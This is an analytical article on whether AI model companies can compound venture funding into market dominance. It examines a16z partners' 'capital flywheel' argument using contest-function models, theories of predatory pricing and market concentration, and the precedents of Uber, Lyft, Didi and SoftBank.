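# Can an AI company raise and spend its way to market dominance? Capital-driven growth and the concentration of the AI industry

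## What is the argument that capital can compound into dominance?

AI companies have been raising sums the software industry had not seen before, and some investors think the money itself may decide who controls the industry. On this view, a company with a leading AI model can raise a large sum, spend it on a better model, win customers with that model, and then raise a much larger sum because of those customers. Investors call this cycle a capital flywheel. A company that sustains the cycle long enough might have more to spend than all the firms that build products on its model, and then take their markets.

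Martin Casado and Sarah Wang, partners at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), made this argument on 19 February 2026 in *Bitter Lessons in Venture vs Growth*, an episode of the Latent Space podcast. Wang described a strategy she saw emerging, in which a company raises money for computing power, achieves a breakthrough, puts it into its own application (she mentioned ChatGPT and Claude Code), gains users quickly, and raises money again when its momentum is greatest. Casado said that if the company can raise three times more in each round, it can outspend "the aggregate of companies on top of you" and will necessarily take their share.

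### The terms of the argument

In a funding round, a company sells new shares to a group of investors at an agreed price. That price implies a value for the whole company, which is called the post-money valuation when it includes the newly raised money. A company that sells a tenth of itself for $6 billion has a post-money valuation of $60 billion. Casado recalled that an investor in an early round used to write a check for $20 million to $60 million and could then "call it a day".

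Funding rounds for companies that train models are larger and more complicated because most of the money goes to compute, the chips and data-center time used to train and run models. Wang put compute at about 80% of a typical round. Often the compute seller takes shares in the startup, and the startup signs a contract to buy compute from it as part of the same negotiation. This contract, called a compute commitment, covers future years, and the buyer often cannot cancel it.

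Model companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, train leading general-purpose models and sell access to them, usually alongside their own applications. Application companies, such as the legal software company Harvey, sell software that relies on models, most of them from other suppliers. The coding tool Cursor was another example until SpaceX bought it in August 2026. Some application companies also use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Model companies and application companies are both AI-native software companies, whose main product is a model or depends on one.

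Application companies use models through an API, or application programming interface. Their software sends a request to the model and gets an answer back, and the model company charges by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. Wang noted that API sales bring in billions of dollars, and that the buyers also compete with the model companies, since both sell applications to the same users.

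Casado said a model company gains two advantages from selling to its competitors. It can see how its API customers use the model and learn which uses are worth pursuing. It can also subsidize its own application while charging outside customers more for the same model. (Competition lawyers call it predatory pricing when a company sells below cost to drive out rivals and recovers the loss later.) Casado said cloud providers and operating system makers have competed with their own customers in similar ways, though more slowly.

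### Five claims

The argument is a chain of five claims:

1. Money buys capability quickly, because training a model takes compute more than it takes a large engineering team.
2. Better capability brings customers.
3. Growth brings a larger next round.
4. One company's funds come to exceed those of everyone who builds on its models.
5. The company that outspends the others takes their markets.

Wang's account covers the middle of the chain, from capability to customers to the next funding round. Casado emphasized the start, where money turns into a model within months, and the end, where the richest company absorbs the rest.

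*Bitter Economics* (Casado, 2025) argued that AI has lifted an old limit on how quickly software companies can turn money into better products. *The Mythical Man-Month* (Brooks, 1975) had argued that extra programmers do not speed up a project in proportion, because newcomers need training and each one adds to the work of coordination. Investors therefore gained little by giving a software startup more money than it could absorb. Casado relied on computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that AI methods that make direct use of computing power end up beating methods that depend on clever design. If Sutton is right, a small team with many chips can turn a large sum into a better product without first hiring thousands of people. On the podcast, Casado spoke of a team of 10 or 20 producing a new model within a year.

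Casado and Nagaraj (2026), in *The 50-year-old law that governed every software company just broke*, reported from the firm's internal data that the larger AI companies have nearly three times the run-rate revenue per employee of other software and technology companies. Run-rate revenue is the latest month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a year, so $500 million in one month counts as $6 billion. The figure fits the point about small teams, but it doesn't account for spending on compute. A company that spends on chips what others spend on salaries will have high revenue per employee even if it earns no more for each dollar it spends. Casado gave an example of how large the compute bill can be in an interview reported by the newsletter The AI Corner. He described a famous model that about 20 people built, probably for more than $2 billion, or about $100 million per person.

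Both investors attached conditions. Wang said that the cycle works only while scaling laws hold, meaning that models keep improving predictably as developers add compute and data. Casado ended his 2025 essay by allowing for a "next wall of complexity". He also wrote in the essay that AI is often a very inefficient way to solve a problem, so much traditional software would survive.

Wang's evidence on customers was that revenue has tended to follow a breakthrough. She cited an unnamed company whose product earned tens of millions of dollars within weeks of its general release, revenue that good software companies have needed seven years to reach. Casado added that demand is real this time. During the internet boom, companies laid fiber-optic cable that nobody used, whereas he saw no idle GPUs, the processors that do most AI work. One unnamed success picked out by an investor is weak evidence,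 and Wang herself noted that a company may be subsidizing its product while it gains users. If so, some of those users came for the low price and might leave when it rises.

Revenue growth can let a company raise more money without selling a larger share of itself. The amount raised equals the fraction of the company sold times its post-money valuation, and investors often value a fast-growing company at a multiple of its revenue. If revenue triples and the multiple stays the same, a company that sold a tenth of itself for $6 billion can sell another tenth for $18 billion. If investors lose confidence and the multiple falls by two thirds, the second tenth sells for $6 billion again.

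A company can also drop out of the cycle at this point. Wang's example was Character.AI, a chatbot company in which her firm invested in January 2023. Its founder, Noam Shazeer, wanted above all to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do any intellectual task, but the product needed the same scarce chips as the research. In August 2024 the company licensed its technology to Google, and Shazeer went back to work there. Large companies have since made similar deals with other startups, licensing their technology and hiring their leading staff without buying them. One of the podcast's hosts suggested that a richer rival had outspent Character.AI. Casado disagreed, and Wang attributed the trouble to the tension between research and product, which she expected OpenAI and Anthropic to feel as well.

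Casado's tripling compounds quickly. Suppose a model company raises $10 billion while all the companies that build on its models raise $50 billion combined. If the model company triples its round each time and the others stay level, it raises $30 billion next and then $90 billion, which is more than all of them together. If the others triple too, the ratio stays at one to five. The claim therefore depends on the difference between the two growth rates, and a better model should also help application companies grow, since their products run on it. The tripling also cannot last. Five rounds of it would turn $10 billion into $2.43 trillion, more than the yearly output of most countries, so the model company would have to overtake the others early.

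The last step in the argument is from outspending to taking markets, and Casado used the word "necessarily" for it. He said he had once thought the outcome depended on how general the models were, but had come to think that money might be enough. In his account, a company that can raise more than all its API customers combined, and can see what they use its model for, can train a model for those uses. In the past, it would have had to wait for its engineers to build a competing product.

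Wang was not convinced. She suggested that for some tasks a slightly better model may no longer be much of an improvement, and the value then lies in services and implementation, the work of making the software useful to a particular customer. She also denied that the contest is zero-sum, because OpenAI or Google DeepMind would then lead in everything, and she still ranked the specialist ElevenLabs first in audio models. Another weakness in Casado's comparison of totals is that a model company with $90 billion has to spread it over research, compute and every market it wants to enter, while each application company can concentrate on one. Whether the larger total wins depends on how far a single training run can serve all those markets.

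### Growth, concentration and entrenchment

When people say that an AI company is becoming dominant, they may mean that it is growing rapidly, that its industry is concentrated, or that nobody can dislodge it. Evidence for one of these is often poor evidence for the others.

Anthropic's revenue in the first six months of 2026 was $16.3 billion, a fourteen-fold increase, according to an analysis of its prospectus in *We Are All Junior Talent Now*. That figure alone doesn't show how fast its rivals grew.

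Concentration is the extent to which a few firms hold most of a market or receive most of its funding. Economists measure it by adding the shares of the largest few firms, or by the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage share. Ten equal firms give an index of 1,000. Three firms with 50%, 30% and 20% give 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800, and a monopoly gives 10,000. Funding and sales can concentrate separately, because a company may attract most of the investors' money while customers keep buying elsewhere, so Casado's argument depends on both of his last two claims.

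Entrenchment is a lead that persists because rivals cannot overcome it even with a better or cheaper product. A market can be concentrated without any company being entrenched. Wang recalled that OpenAI's GPT-4 ranked first for nine or ten months, that in March 2024 a new open-source model with leading scores seemed to appear every day, and that by February 2026 the field felt like an oligopoly, a market with only a few sellers. She concluded that the industry's structure is very hard to predict. The flywheel entrenches a leader only while it can keep raising more than its rivals, and none of the five claims describes an advantage that would protect a company whose next funding round fails.

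### Two futures

Casado himself did not predict dominance. He said the industry could go one of two ways. In one, demand for software is practically unlimited and nobody keeps a technical lead for long, because other models soon catch up with each new release. Developers rewrite the world's software, the market splits into many parts, and many companies do well. In the other, models generalize so well that they can take over everything beyond them if a company just spends three times more money on training, and a few such companies share the market.

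He thought part of the answer is that many tasks call for general ability. Investors had once expected specialized coding models to succeed, but in his view none had. When he writes software with a model, he also asks it about compliance, has it search the web and talks over ideas with it. If most work is like this, the most general model wins whatever the task. One of the hosts partly disagreed, expecting OpenAI to keep releasing a separate coding version of its main model.

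Casado's chief doubt was about money. He said the companies come out ahead if a model's earnings are compared with what it cost to train, but lose money if those earnings are compared with spending on the next model. In a hypothetical case, a model that cost $1 billion and brought in $2 billion looks profitable until the next one costs $3 billion. Because models go out of date quickly, the companies depend on investors to pay for each new one. Casado called this "borrowing against the future" and expected it to become unsustainable at some point, after which the market would fragment again, though he allowed that cheaper compute might save the companies. He said several times that nobody knows the answer. The firm's own summary of the episode, a16z's *AI's Capital Flywheel* (2026), was less guarded, describing "how" model companies can raise more than everyone who builds on them.

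### The speakers' interests and later statements

Andreessen Horowitz invests in the companies under discussion. The podcast touched on its stakes in Cursor and in two model developers, Thinking Machines Lab and World Labs, and Casado spoke of the firm's seats on the boards of such companies. In August 2026 SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor, and the payments company Stripe agreed to buy OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to many suppliers' models. The two deals were worth more than $8 billion to the firm, according to The Information's *How Andreessen Horowitz Turned Its AI Bets Into an $8 Billion Bonanza*. The same month the firm announced a $1.1 billion fund for chips, data centers and other AI hardware in *The Machine Age Fund*.

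A firm that raises and invests large funds benefits when people believe that capital reliably produces growth, so its statements about the speed of the cycle call for the most caution. Casado had less to gain by raising the prospect that model companies will absorb application companies, because that prospect is awkward for an investor in application companies.

Over the rest of 2026, Casado leaned toward expecting a fragmented industry. In May, Casado and Nagaraj wrote that returns would go to those who deploy capital quickly, but they expected this to create more chances to build large companies. In August, Wang, Bornstein and Casado (2026), in *Cursor + SpaceXAI*, favored betting on the team that iterates fastest over the team with the most resources. That advice is in tension with their explanation of the sale, which was that Cursor could not keep competing without far more compute. Five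 days later, Casado (2026), in *OpenRouter & Stripe*, described AI companies as trading partners that specialize in what they do best and exchange tokens much as firms exchange money. He was celebrating the sale of a company that his firm had backed since its seed round.

In the interview that The AI Corner reported after the two deals, he guessed that the big model companies would keep about 80% of the market by revenue, while 60% of tokens would go through smaller suppliers and open-source models. The market would then be an oligopoly by revenue but fragmented by use, with room for many small suppliers, which the image of the expanding star did not allow. He expected the compute shortage to ease in about 2028. He also said that customers switch models less often than people had assumed, partly because they have already paid for credits with one supplier. If that holds, a leading company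 could keep much of its revenue even after losing its funding advantage, a protection that the February argument did not include.

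## When does a funding lead grow, and when does it fade?

### A race between growth rates

At Casado's tripling rate, a model company takes longer to get ahead when the companies that build on its models are also raising more each round. Suppose a model company raises $10 billion and triples that amount each round, while the companies that build on its models raise $40 billion between them and increase that by half each round. The model company's rounds are $10 billion, $30 billion, $90 billion and $270 billion, against $40 billion, $60 billion, $90 billion and $135 billion for the others. The two sides raise the same amount in the third round, and in the fourth the model company raises twice as much as all the others together. In total funds raised, the model company is still behind after the third round, with $130 billion against $190 billion, but ahead after the fourth, with $400 billion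 against $325 billion.

The model company starts with a quarter of the application companies' total funding. Its rounds triple in size while their funding grows 1.5 times, so its funding relative to theirs doubles each round and it catches up after two rounds. If its rounds only double, it needs nearly five rounds to catch up. If its rounds triple but the application companies' funding doubles, it needs between three and four. If its rounds triple once and then grow at the same pace as the others' funding, it stays at half their total.

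The argument therefore depends on rounds continuing to triple until one reaches $270 billion, but it includes no reason why they should triple. If investors pay for customer growth, the next round depends on how many customers the company won with the last one, and a rival with its own funding is competing for the same customers.

### Two rivals and one market

Let K1 and K2 be the amounts that two model companies spend in a round, and let the first company's market share s depend on both:

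s = K1^r / (K1^r + K2^r)

The exponent r measures how sensitive market share is to spending. If one company spends $30 billion and the other spends $10 billion, the bigger spender gets 75% of the market when r is 1, 90% when r is 2, and 63% when r is 0.5. When r is 0, the companies split the market evenly whatever they spend.

Economists call this a contest function. *Contest Functions* (Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2012) reviews its use in research on advertising, patent races, lobbying and war, where s is usually the chance of winning a prize. It describes contests with a low exponent as noisy, because effort has little influence on who wins. As the exponent approaches infinity, the highest spender takes everything. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) describes the version with r = 1 as well suited to market competition, since each extra dollar wins some share, but less than the dollar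 before. Against a rival spending $10 billion, a company's first $10 billion buys half the market, the next $10 billion another 17 percentage points, and the third only 8.

Suppose the money each company raises in the next round is proportional to its share raised to a power a, which measures how strongly investors favor the leader. At a = 1, a company with twice its rival's share raises twice as much money. At a = 1.5, it raises 2.8 times as much. The ratio of the two companies' shares is (K1/K2)^r, so the ratio of their next rounds is (K1/K2)^(ar). Each round therefore raises the funding ratio to the power a × r. The table shows the case of a company that starts with three times its rival's money.

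| a × r | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 3.0 | 3.7 | 4.9 | 6.7 | 9.8 | 15.4 |
| 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.8 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.4 |

For funding, only the product of the exponents r and a matters. After five rounds, a 3:1 lead grows to about 15:1 if the product is 1.2, stays at 3:1 if it is 1, and shrinks to about 1.4:1 if it is 0.8. If r is 0.8, the market on its own would shrink the lead, but an a of 1.5 for investors raises the product to 1.2, so the lead grows.

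The exponent can change from round to round. Three rounds at 1.2 followed by two at 0.8 leave the ratio at about 3.4:1, close to where it started. In the extreme case, a single round in which spending has no effect on share, perhaps because every company has the same freely available model, returns the ratio in this model to 1:1, however large it had become.

Other repeated contests have the same threshold. In *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025), players stake part of their resources and the winner takes both stakes. When the exponent is 1, a player who stakes 3 against an opponent's 1 wins three-quarters of the time, and so on average gets back the 3 it staked. The player gets back 3.6 with an exponent of 2 and about 2.5 with an exponent of 0.5.

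Oliveira (2018), in *Balls-in-bins with feedback and Brownian Motion*, studied a process in which new customers arrive one at a time. The chance that a customer picks a product is proportional to the number of customers it already has, raised to a power p. When p is above 1, one product eventually wins every new customer. When p is below 1, the shares even out, and when p is exactly 1, they settle at a split that depends on chance. Customers never leave a product in this process, so an early lead fades slowly. When p is one half or less, the leader is certain to lose the lead eventually. But at p = 0.25, the time this takes grows with the cube of the initial number of customers, so a product that clearly leads when there are 1,000 customers might stay ahead for about a billion more. A company can therefore keep its lead for a long time even in a market that doesn't tend toward monopoly.

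### When one company spends better

The calculations so far assume that a dollar buys the same result for both companies. Jia and colleagues also gave a version of the function in which one contestant gets more out of each unit of effort. Suppose the smaller company's spending is 25% more effective, because its researchers are better or its product suits customers more, and take a = 1 and r = 1.2. If the leader has twice the smaller company's money, its advantage shrinks to 1.8:1 after one round. If it has four times the money, its advantage grows to 4.2:1. Above a starting ratio of just over 3:1, the richer company pulls away from a rival that spends more effectively, which is entrenchment in the strict sense.

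At r = 0.8 there is no such line. The company that spends better ends up with about three times the other's funds, whichever started ahead. A steady 3:1 funding lead is therefore poor evidence that capital compounds, since it could equally come from having a somewhat better product every year.

These results also assume that share depends on the ratio of spending. In another common version, which Jia and colleagues call the logit form, it depends on the difference. Suppose a gap of $20 billion gives the leader three times its rival's share. If both companies then triple their spending, the gap becomes $60 billion and the leader has 27 times its rival's share, although the ratio of their budgets has not changed. If AI competition works this way, bigger rounds favor the leader even when everyone's funding grows equally fast. Which version fits the AI industry is an empirical question.

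### What moves the exponents

Diminishing returns lower r. When customers can no longer tell a better model from a good one, extra spending on training wins few of them. Wang's doubt about the value of small improvements on some tasks is in effect a doubt about r. Imitation also lowers r. If followers can reproduce in months what the leader spent billions to discover, the leader's spending also improves its rivals' products. *Beyond Private or Public* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) models developers that learn from one another's advances in this way. It also includes an opposing effect, in which a company with more users collects more data that it can use to improve its product.

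Switching costs lower r, because they keep customers where they are whatever rivals spend, but they also help the company that already has the customers. Spending may therefore affect market share a great deal early on, when most buyers have not yet chosen a supplier, and much less later. A company that led at the end of the early period could then keep its share without continuing to outspend its rivals.

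Investors determine a. If the leader has three times its rival's revenue and investors value each dollar of that revenue 1.5 times as highly as the rival's, the leader raises 4.5 times as much by selling the same fraction of its equity, so a is about 1.4. Herding has this effect, because investors who treat other people's investments as evidence crowd into the company that has already raised the most. Doubts about profit can have the opposite effect. If investors think the leader is buying its revenue with subsidies and value each dollar of it at two thirds of the rival's, the leader raises only twice as much and a falls to about 0.6. A general loss of confidence can shrink both companies' rounds without changing the ratio between them.

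The model also assumes that each company spends all its money on the contest, but in practice companies choose how much to spend. Hirshleifer (1991) argued in *The Paradox of Power* that poorer contestants often gain on richer ones because they have reason to put a larger share of their resources into the struggle. The richer side gains ground only when the conflict is decisive enough, which here means that r is high enough.

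A company that falls behind may also give up. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) analyzes contests made up of a series of battles. If only the number of battles each side has won matters, an early win affects how both sides play from then on. If the contest may return to its starting point after each battle, nobody's dominance lasts. Model releases could fit either pattern. When a new generation makes the previous one obsolete, a company that lost the last battle has a reason to keep spending.

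### Attacking a rival's funding

In the model, the richer company wins by attracting customers and then investors. In the older "long purse" theory of predatory pricing, it wins by outlasting a poorer rival while both lose money.

*Excess Liquidity against Predation* (Zusai, 2012) summarizes Lester Telser's 1966 analysis of the long purse. Telser expected a rational incumbent to buy the newcomer out instead of fighting, and to use the threat of a price war to lower the purchase price. The newcomer should therefore keep large reserves, since a company that can survive a price war can ask for more. In a simple model by Jean-Pierre Benoit (1984), the newcomer has only enough money for one period of losses, so it foresees the fight and never enters. These versions of the theory predict cheap takeovers and newcomers that stay out of the market, but very few price wars.

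The standard objection comes from the economist John McGee, who reexamined the 1911 Standard Oil case in 1958. He argued that a large company loses more than its victim when it cuts prices, because it sells more. If a company with 90% of a market and a rival with 10% both sell at $5 below cost, the large one loses $9 for every dollar the small one loses. McGee also thought an efficient victim would not run out of money, because investors would see its good prospects and lend to it until the price war ended. In *Predatory Pricing* (2000), Bolton, Brodley and Riordan accepted the lending objection to the simple theory of predatory pricing and said economists had largely dropped the theory because of it.

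Bolton and Scharfstein (1990), in *A Theory of Predation Based on Agency Problems in Financial Contracting*, replied that investors have good reasons not to lend so freely. They cannot watch everything a company's managers do, so they provide money in stages and threaten to stop if results are poor. The threat encourages managers to work hard, but it also gives a rival a reason to hurt the company's results so that investors cut off its funding.

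A numerical version of a model in *Predatory pricing*, a set of lecture notes from Carlos III University of Madrid, shows how the attack works. A young company needs $100 million for its next product. If its managers work hard, the product has an 80% chance of bringing in $150 million. That is $120 million on average, so the project is worth funding. But the managers could neglect it, let it fail, and gain $40 million in private benefits. To get them to work hard, investors must leave them at least $50 million if the product succeeds, since 80% of $50 million is $40 million. That leaves investors an 80% chance of receiving $100 million, so they will put in at most $80 million, and the company has to find the other $20 million itself.

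In a normal year, a company that needs investors to fund a project earns $30 million and gets its funding. If a richer rival starts a price war that cuts those earnings to $10 million, the investors refuse, although the project is as good as before. The price war also reduces the rival's earnings by $20 million. But if the rival would make $100 million more from a successful product with the market to itself, and the product has an 80% chance of success, its expected gain is $80 million, so the price war is profitable.

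Investors could defend the company by promising to fund it even after a bad year. If they promised a 75% chance of funding, the rival's expected gain from a price war would fall to $20 million, no more than the war would cost it. But managers who know they will probably be funded after a bad year have less reason to avoid one. Bolton and Scharfstein's best contract balances deterring the rival against motivating managers, and sometimes no contract can do both.

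This answers McGee even under his own assumptions. The working-paper version, *Agency Problems, Financial Contracting, and Predation*, assumes everyone knows that the victim's production is a good investment. The attack still works because it damages the victim's relations with its creditors. Bolton and colleagues added that lenders cannot simply write an exception for price wars into the contract. An outsider may be unable to tell whether a rival's prices or bad management caused a loss, and proving the cause in court is slow and uncertain.

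The theory applies only if the victim depends on outside money that arrives in stages and its results are uncertain enough for a bad year to have several explanations. Zusai pointed out that the attack in Bolton and Scharfstein's model would not happen if the company were sure to do well when left alone. He also showed that the threat of attack can do damage without a price war, because a newcomer with little capital of its own may stay small so that it is not worth driving out. As evidence, he cited Josh Lerner's 1995 study of disk-drive makers in the 1980s, which linked a slump in the capital market to price cuts against entrants with little money of their own.

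Application companies that depend on repeated venture rounds meet the first condition, and in a young market their results are hard enough to interpret. OpenAI and Anthropic fit the role of attacker less well. The theory assumes an attacker that never runs out of money, but both have relied on investors who can decline to fund the next round. A price war with application companies would also hurt the two companies' own finances, and a competitor such as Google, with large profits from other businesses, could use the same tactic against them.

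### Costs that grow with the market

A market can also end up with few companies when none of them tries to drive out the others. *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (Sutton, 1991) gives the leading explanation, which is based on sunk costs, the costs a company cannot recover if it leaves the market. In some industries, technology sets these costs. For example, every producer may need one plant of a certain size, so a larger market has room for more companies. In other industries, companies can win customers by spending more on research or advertising. When such a market grows, existing companies raise their spending and newcomers have to match it, so the number of companies stays small. Economists call these costs endogenous because competition between the companies determines them.

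The contest function can reproduce the effect in a simpler model than Sutton's. Suppose N identical companies compete for a market with total revenue S. Each pays $1 billion to enter and then raises its spending until another dollar would bring in only a dollar of revenue, which happens when it spends r × S × (N − 1)/N². Each receives S/N in revenue. When r = 1, this leaves S/N² to cover the entry cost, so the number of companies the market can support grows with the square root of its size. When r is above 1, the money left over falls to zero once N reaches r/(r − 1), however large the market is.

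| Market revenue | Companies at r = 1 | Companies at r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 10 | 4 |
| $400 billion | 20 | 5 |
| $10 trillion | 100 | 5 |

The five companies in the largest market each spend $1.92 trillion, or 96% of their revenue. This market is concentrated but not very profitable, which is close to Casado's worry that each model's earnings go into the next one.

Sutton's prediction concerns the minimum level of concentration, and data from other industries mostly support it. *Are Sutton's Predictions Robust?* (Robinson and Chiang, 1996) compared markets with the two kinds of sunk cost. Where technology fixed the cost, the minimum was lower and fell faster as markets grew. For research-intensive industries, Sutton's 1998 book *Technology and Market Structure* introduced a measure he called alpha. John Vahaly, reviewing the book, described it as the profit a new entrant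 could make relative to what existing companies spend on research. If a newcomer can profit by greatly outspending the leaders, a market of many small companies cannot last, because some company will try it.

Applied to AI, the theory predicts that only a few companies will train leading models even if demand becomes enormous, provided that better models keep attracting customers. This prediction doesn't depend on investors favoring the leader. It also doesn't identify which company will lead, since the number of companies could stay at five while their ranking changed every year. Open-weight models weaken the prediction, because a newcomer that starts from one can avoid much of the cost of training. An application company that rents its model doesn't need to train one at all, so a few model companies could supply a large and crowded market for applications.

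### From a larger total to a single market

Casado's last step, from outspending the application companies to taking their markets, compares one company's total funds with everyone else's. Game theorists study how a total differs from what reaches each contest using Colonel Blotto games, named after an imaginary officer who must divide his troops among several battlefields. *Proportional resource allocation in dynamic n-player Blotto games* (2020) proves that when players compete in a series of contests from one fixed budget, with r = 1 in each, there is an equilibrium in which every player divides its remaining money among the remaining contests in proportion to their value.

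A model company with $90 billion that followed this rule in ten equally valuable application markets would spend $9 billion on each. A specialist that spent $12 billion in one of those markets would get 57% of that market, although its total budget is less than a seventh of the model company's.

The answer changes if much of the model company's spending serves all ten markets at once. If half of its $90 billion pays for general capability that counts fully in every market, and the rest is divided equally, the model company has the equivalent of $49.5 billion in each market and the specialist's share drops to about 20%. Casado's future of a few all-purpose models could come about this way. But if the specialist can rent the same model, it also benefits from the general capability. Leaving aside what it pays for access, it then competes with the equivalent of $57 billion and takes 54% of its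 market. General models therefore threaten application companies most when the supplier keeps the best version for itself or charges so much for it that the specialist has little left to spend.

Even when all the companies compete in the same market, the application companies' combined funding can be misleading. If a model company with $90 billion competes against ten application companies with $9 billion each, it gets half the market at r = 1. At r = 0.8 it gets 39%, because diminishing returns hurt one large budget more than ten small ones. At r = 1.2 it gets 61%, but the application companies could get back to half by merging. Smaller companies therefore have the strongest reason to merge under the same conditions that let a funding lead compound through the market. Cursor made this kind of choice when it sold to SpaceX.

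A model company also might not have to cut prices in every market. Bolton and colleagues described a strategy in which a company cuts prices in one market to build a reputation, so that rivals elsewhere expect the same treatment. A model company that defeated one application company in a price war could in this way discourage investment in many others. The tactic works only if the others are unsure how far the company will go. If they know that further price wars would lose it money, they learn little from the first about whether it would start another.

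Controlling supply could cost a company less than a price war. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) presents a formal model in which a company that supplies AI models and also sells applications can profit by giving rival applications worse terms. The formal model has a single dominant supplier, however, while three major companies were selling API access to businesses in April 2026, according to the paper. An application company that gets bad terms from one of them can switch to another, or to an open-weight model, if switching costs are low enough.

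How easily a company can switch AI suppliers depends partly on how its current supplier has behaved. In *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025), a company that deploys AI chooses between its existing developer and a new entrant. If the existing developer charges low fees in the first period, the company uses that developer's model more and learns things specific to it, which makes the company more likely to stay. If the existing developer is more open, the entrant becomes more attractive. A supplier that charges high early fees to hold back an application company therefore also gives that company less reason to stay.

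## Has outspending rivals with investors' money worked before?

In the 2010s, several startups tried to win markets by raising more money than their rivals and spending it fast, mostly on cheap rides, drivers' bonuses and office leases. They are the nearest precedent for Casado's flywheel, because investors paid for growth and that growth led them to pay more.

### Blitzscaling and the Vision Fund

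Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, and the entrepreneur Chris Yeh gave the strategy its best-known name, blitzscaling. *The Blitzscaling Basics* (Hoffman and Yeh, 2019) defines it as putting speed ahead of efficiency without waiting to find out whether the sacrifice will be worth it. An ordinary startup faces the same uncertainty but spends carefully while it learns what customers want. Hoffman and Yeh thought blitzscaling made sense for companies that already had a product in strong demand and faced intense competition for a large prize.

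In *Blitzscaling*, Reid Hoffman and Chris Yeh expected the payoff from rapid growth to come from "first-scaler advantage". The first company to reach a large size attracts the best employees and gives investors more confidence, so it can raise more money and grow further. The company needs more than money, however, because its organization has to grow along with sales. Between 1996 and 1999, Amazon's revenue rose from $5.1 million to $1.64 billion and its staff from 151 to 7,600. Oracle focused so heavily on sales around 1990 that its technology and finances fell behind, and it nearly went bankrupt. Hoffman is a venture capitalist, and most of their examples are companies that succeeded.

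The Japanese conglomerate SoftBank applied similar thinking as an investor. Its founder, Masayoshi Son, raised almost $100 billion for the Vision Fund. The entire US venture capital industry had invested $75.3 billion in 2016, according to Bloomberg Businessweek's *Masayoshi Son, SoftBank, and the $100 Billion Blitz on Sand Hill Road* (2018). The fund looked for the most successful startup in a category and invested $100 million or more in it, sometimes billions. In Marinova's *SoftBank Investors Explain the Mega-Fund's Aggressive Investment Strategy* (2018), Jeffrey Housenbold, one of the fund's managing partners, said that in industries where the winner takes most of the market, the company with more capital early on can hire more talent, buy smaller competitors, advertise aggressively and capture customers.

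Son also pressured companies to take his money by threatening to fund their rivals. He told a co-founder of the online lender SoFi that he would put $1 billion into online lending, and that SoFi could decide whether it or its competitors got the money. The Chinese ride-hailing company Didi had already raised $10 billion and did not want more, but it took $5 billion in 2017 after Son suggested he might back a competitor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the eccentric, relentless deal making of SoftBank's Masayoshi Son* (2018). Uber accepted SoftBank's money after a similar warning about Lyft, and its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, said he would "rather have their capital cannon behind me".

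These investments could hurt competitors before any price war began. Bloomberg Businessweek found that other venture capitalists thought carefully before funding a startup that would compete with a SoftBank company. In Bolton and Scharfstein's theory, a rich company has to damage a rival's results before the rival's investors withdraw. Here, the size of the leader's funding could be enough to keep investors away from its rivals.

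### Uber, Lyft and Didi

*Venture Predation* (Wansley and Weinstein, 2023) collects the finances of three startups that sold below cost. Wansley and Weinstein are law professors, and one of them used to be general counsel of a self-driving car startup.

| Company | Raised privately | Reported losses | Highest private valuation | Value at the end of the first day of trading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
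| Uber | About $24 billion by 2019 | $12.0 billion, 2014–2018 | $76 billion | $69.7 billion, May 2019 |
| WeWork | Over $12 billion by 2019 | $3.0 billion, 2016–2018 | $47 billion | $9.5 billion, October 2021 |
| Bird | $565 million from February to June 2018 | $372 million, 2018–2020 | $2.5 billion | About $2.3 billion, November 2021 |

Uber paid drivers bonuses and gave riders discounts and free trips. A 2014 advertisement promised fares 50% below taxi fares. Taxi companies could not match Uber's prices because cities fixed most taxi fares. Ride-hailing apps carried 12% of New York's combined taxi and ride-hailing trips in January 2015 and 76% in February 2020. Uber, which had more funding than the taxi companies, won customers from them and has kept most of what it gained.

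Uber had much less success against Lyft, which offered nearly the same service and could also raise venture capital. Uber had over 90% of the US ride-hailing market in early 2015. According to figures that the marketing site Backlinko compiled from several data firms, Lyft's share rose from 7% in February 2015 to 14% in October 2016, 25% in October 2017 and 33% in March 2021, then fell to 24% by March 2024. Wansley and Weinstein blame Uber's losses to Lyft on the scandals of 2017 and 2018, but Lyft had already reached 19% by February 2017, even though Uber was spending billions of dollars to extend its lead.

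Lyft survived Uber's spending mainly because riders and drivers could switch easily between the two companies. About 19% of American ride-hailing customers use both apps, according to Backlinko, and many drivers worked for both companies. Uber even created fake Lyft accounts to find out what Lyft was paying nearby drivers so that it could offer them more. Lyft (2026) reported free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, of $1.1 billion for the twelve months to June 2026.

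Uber took a long time to start recovering its money. It made its first quarterly operating profit in the second quarter of 2023, ten years after its heavy fundraising began with a $258 million round. Its operating profit was $1.1 billion for 2023 and $2.8 billion for 2024. Together these come to about a third of the losses in the table, which exclude those from 2019 to 2022. The profits also include Uber's food delivery business, so ride-hailing alone has recovered less.

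Higher prices helped. Average US ride-hailing fares rose 92% between January 2018 and July 2021, although a shortage of drivers explains part of the increase. Prices were still rising in 2026, when the driver-data firm Gridwise put Uber's median second-quarter fare at $18.01, up 10.3% in a year, and Lyft's at $14.99, up 7.1%. Uber now has the larger share of a duopoly with Lyft, not the monopoly its investors paid for, and neither company needs to subsidize heavily. The trade publication PYMNTS's *Uber and Lyft Stopped Competing and Started Thriving* describes Lyft as holding its gains.

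Uber lost to Didi in China. Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, said in early 2016 that the company was losing more than $1 billion a year there. That August, Uber sold its Chinese business to Didi for a little under a fifth of the combined company. Uber had raised huge sums, but it was fighting price wars on several continents, while Didi could concentrate on one country, like the specialist in the Colonel Blotto example. Didi has led the Chinese market since, although regulators kept its app out of Chinese app stores for about a year and a half from July 2021.

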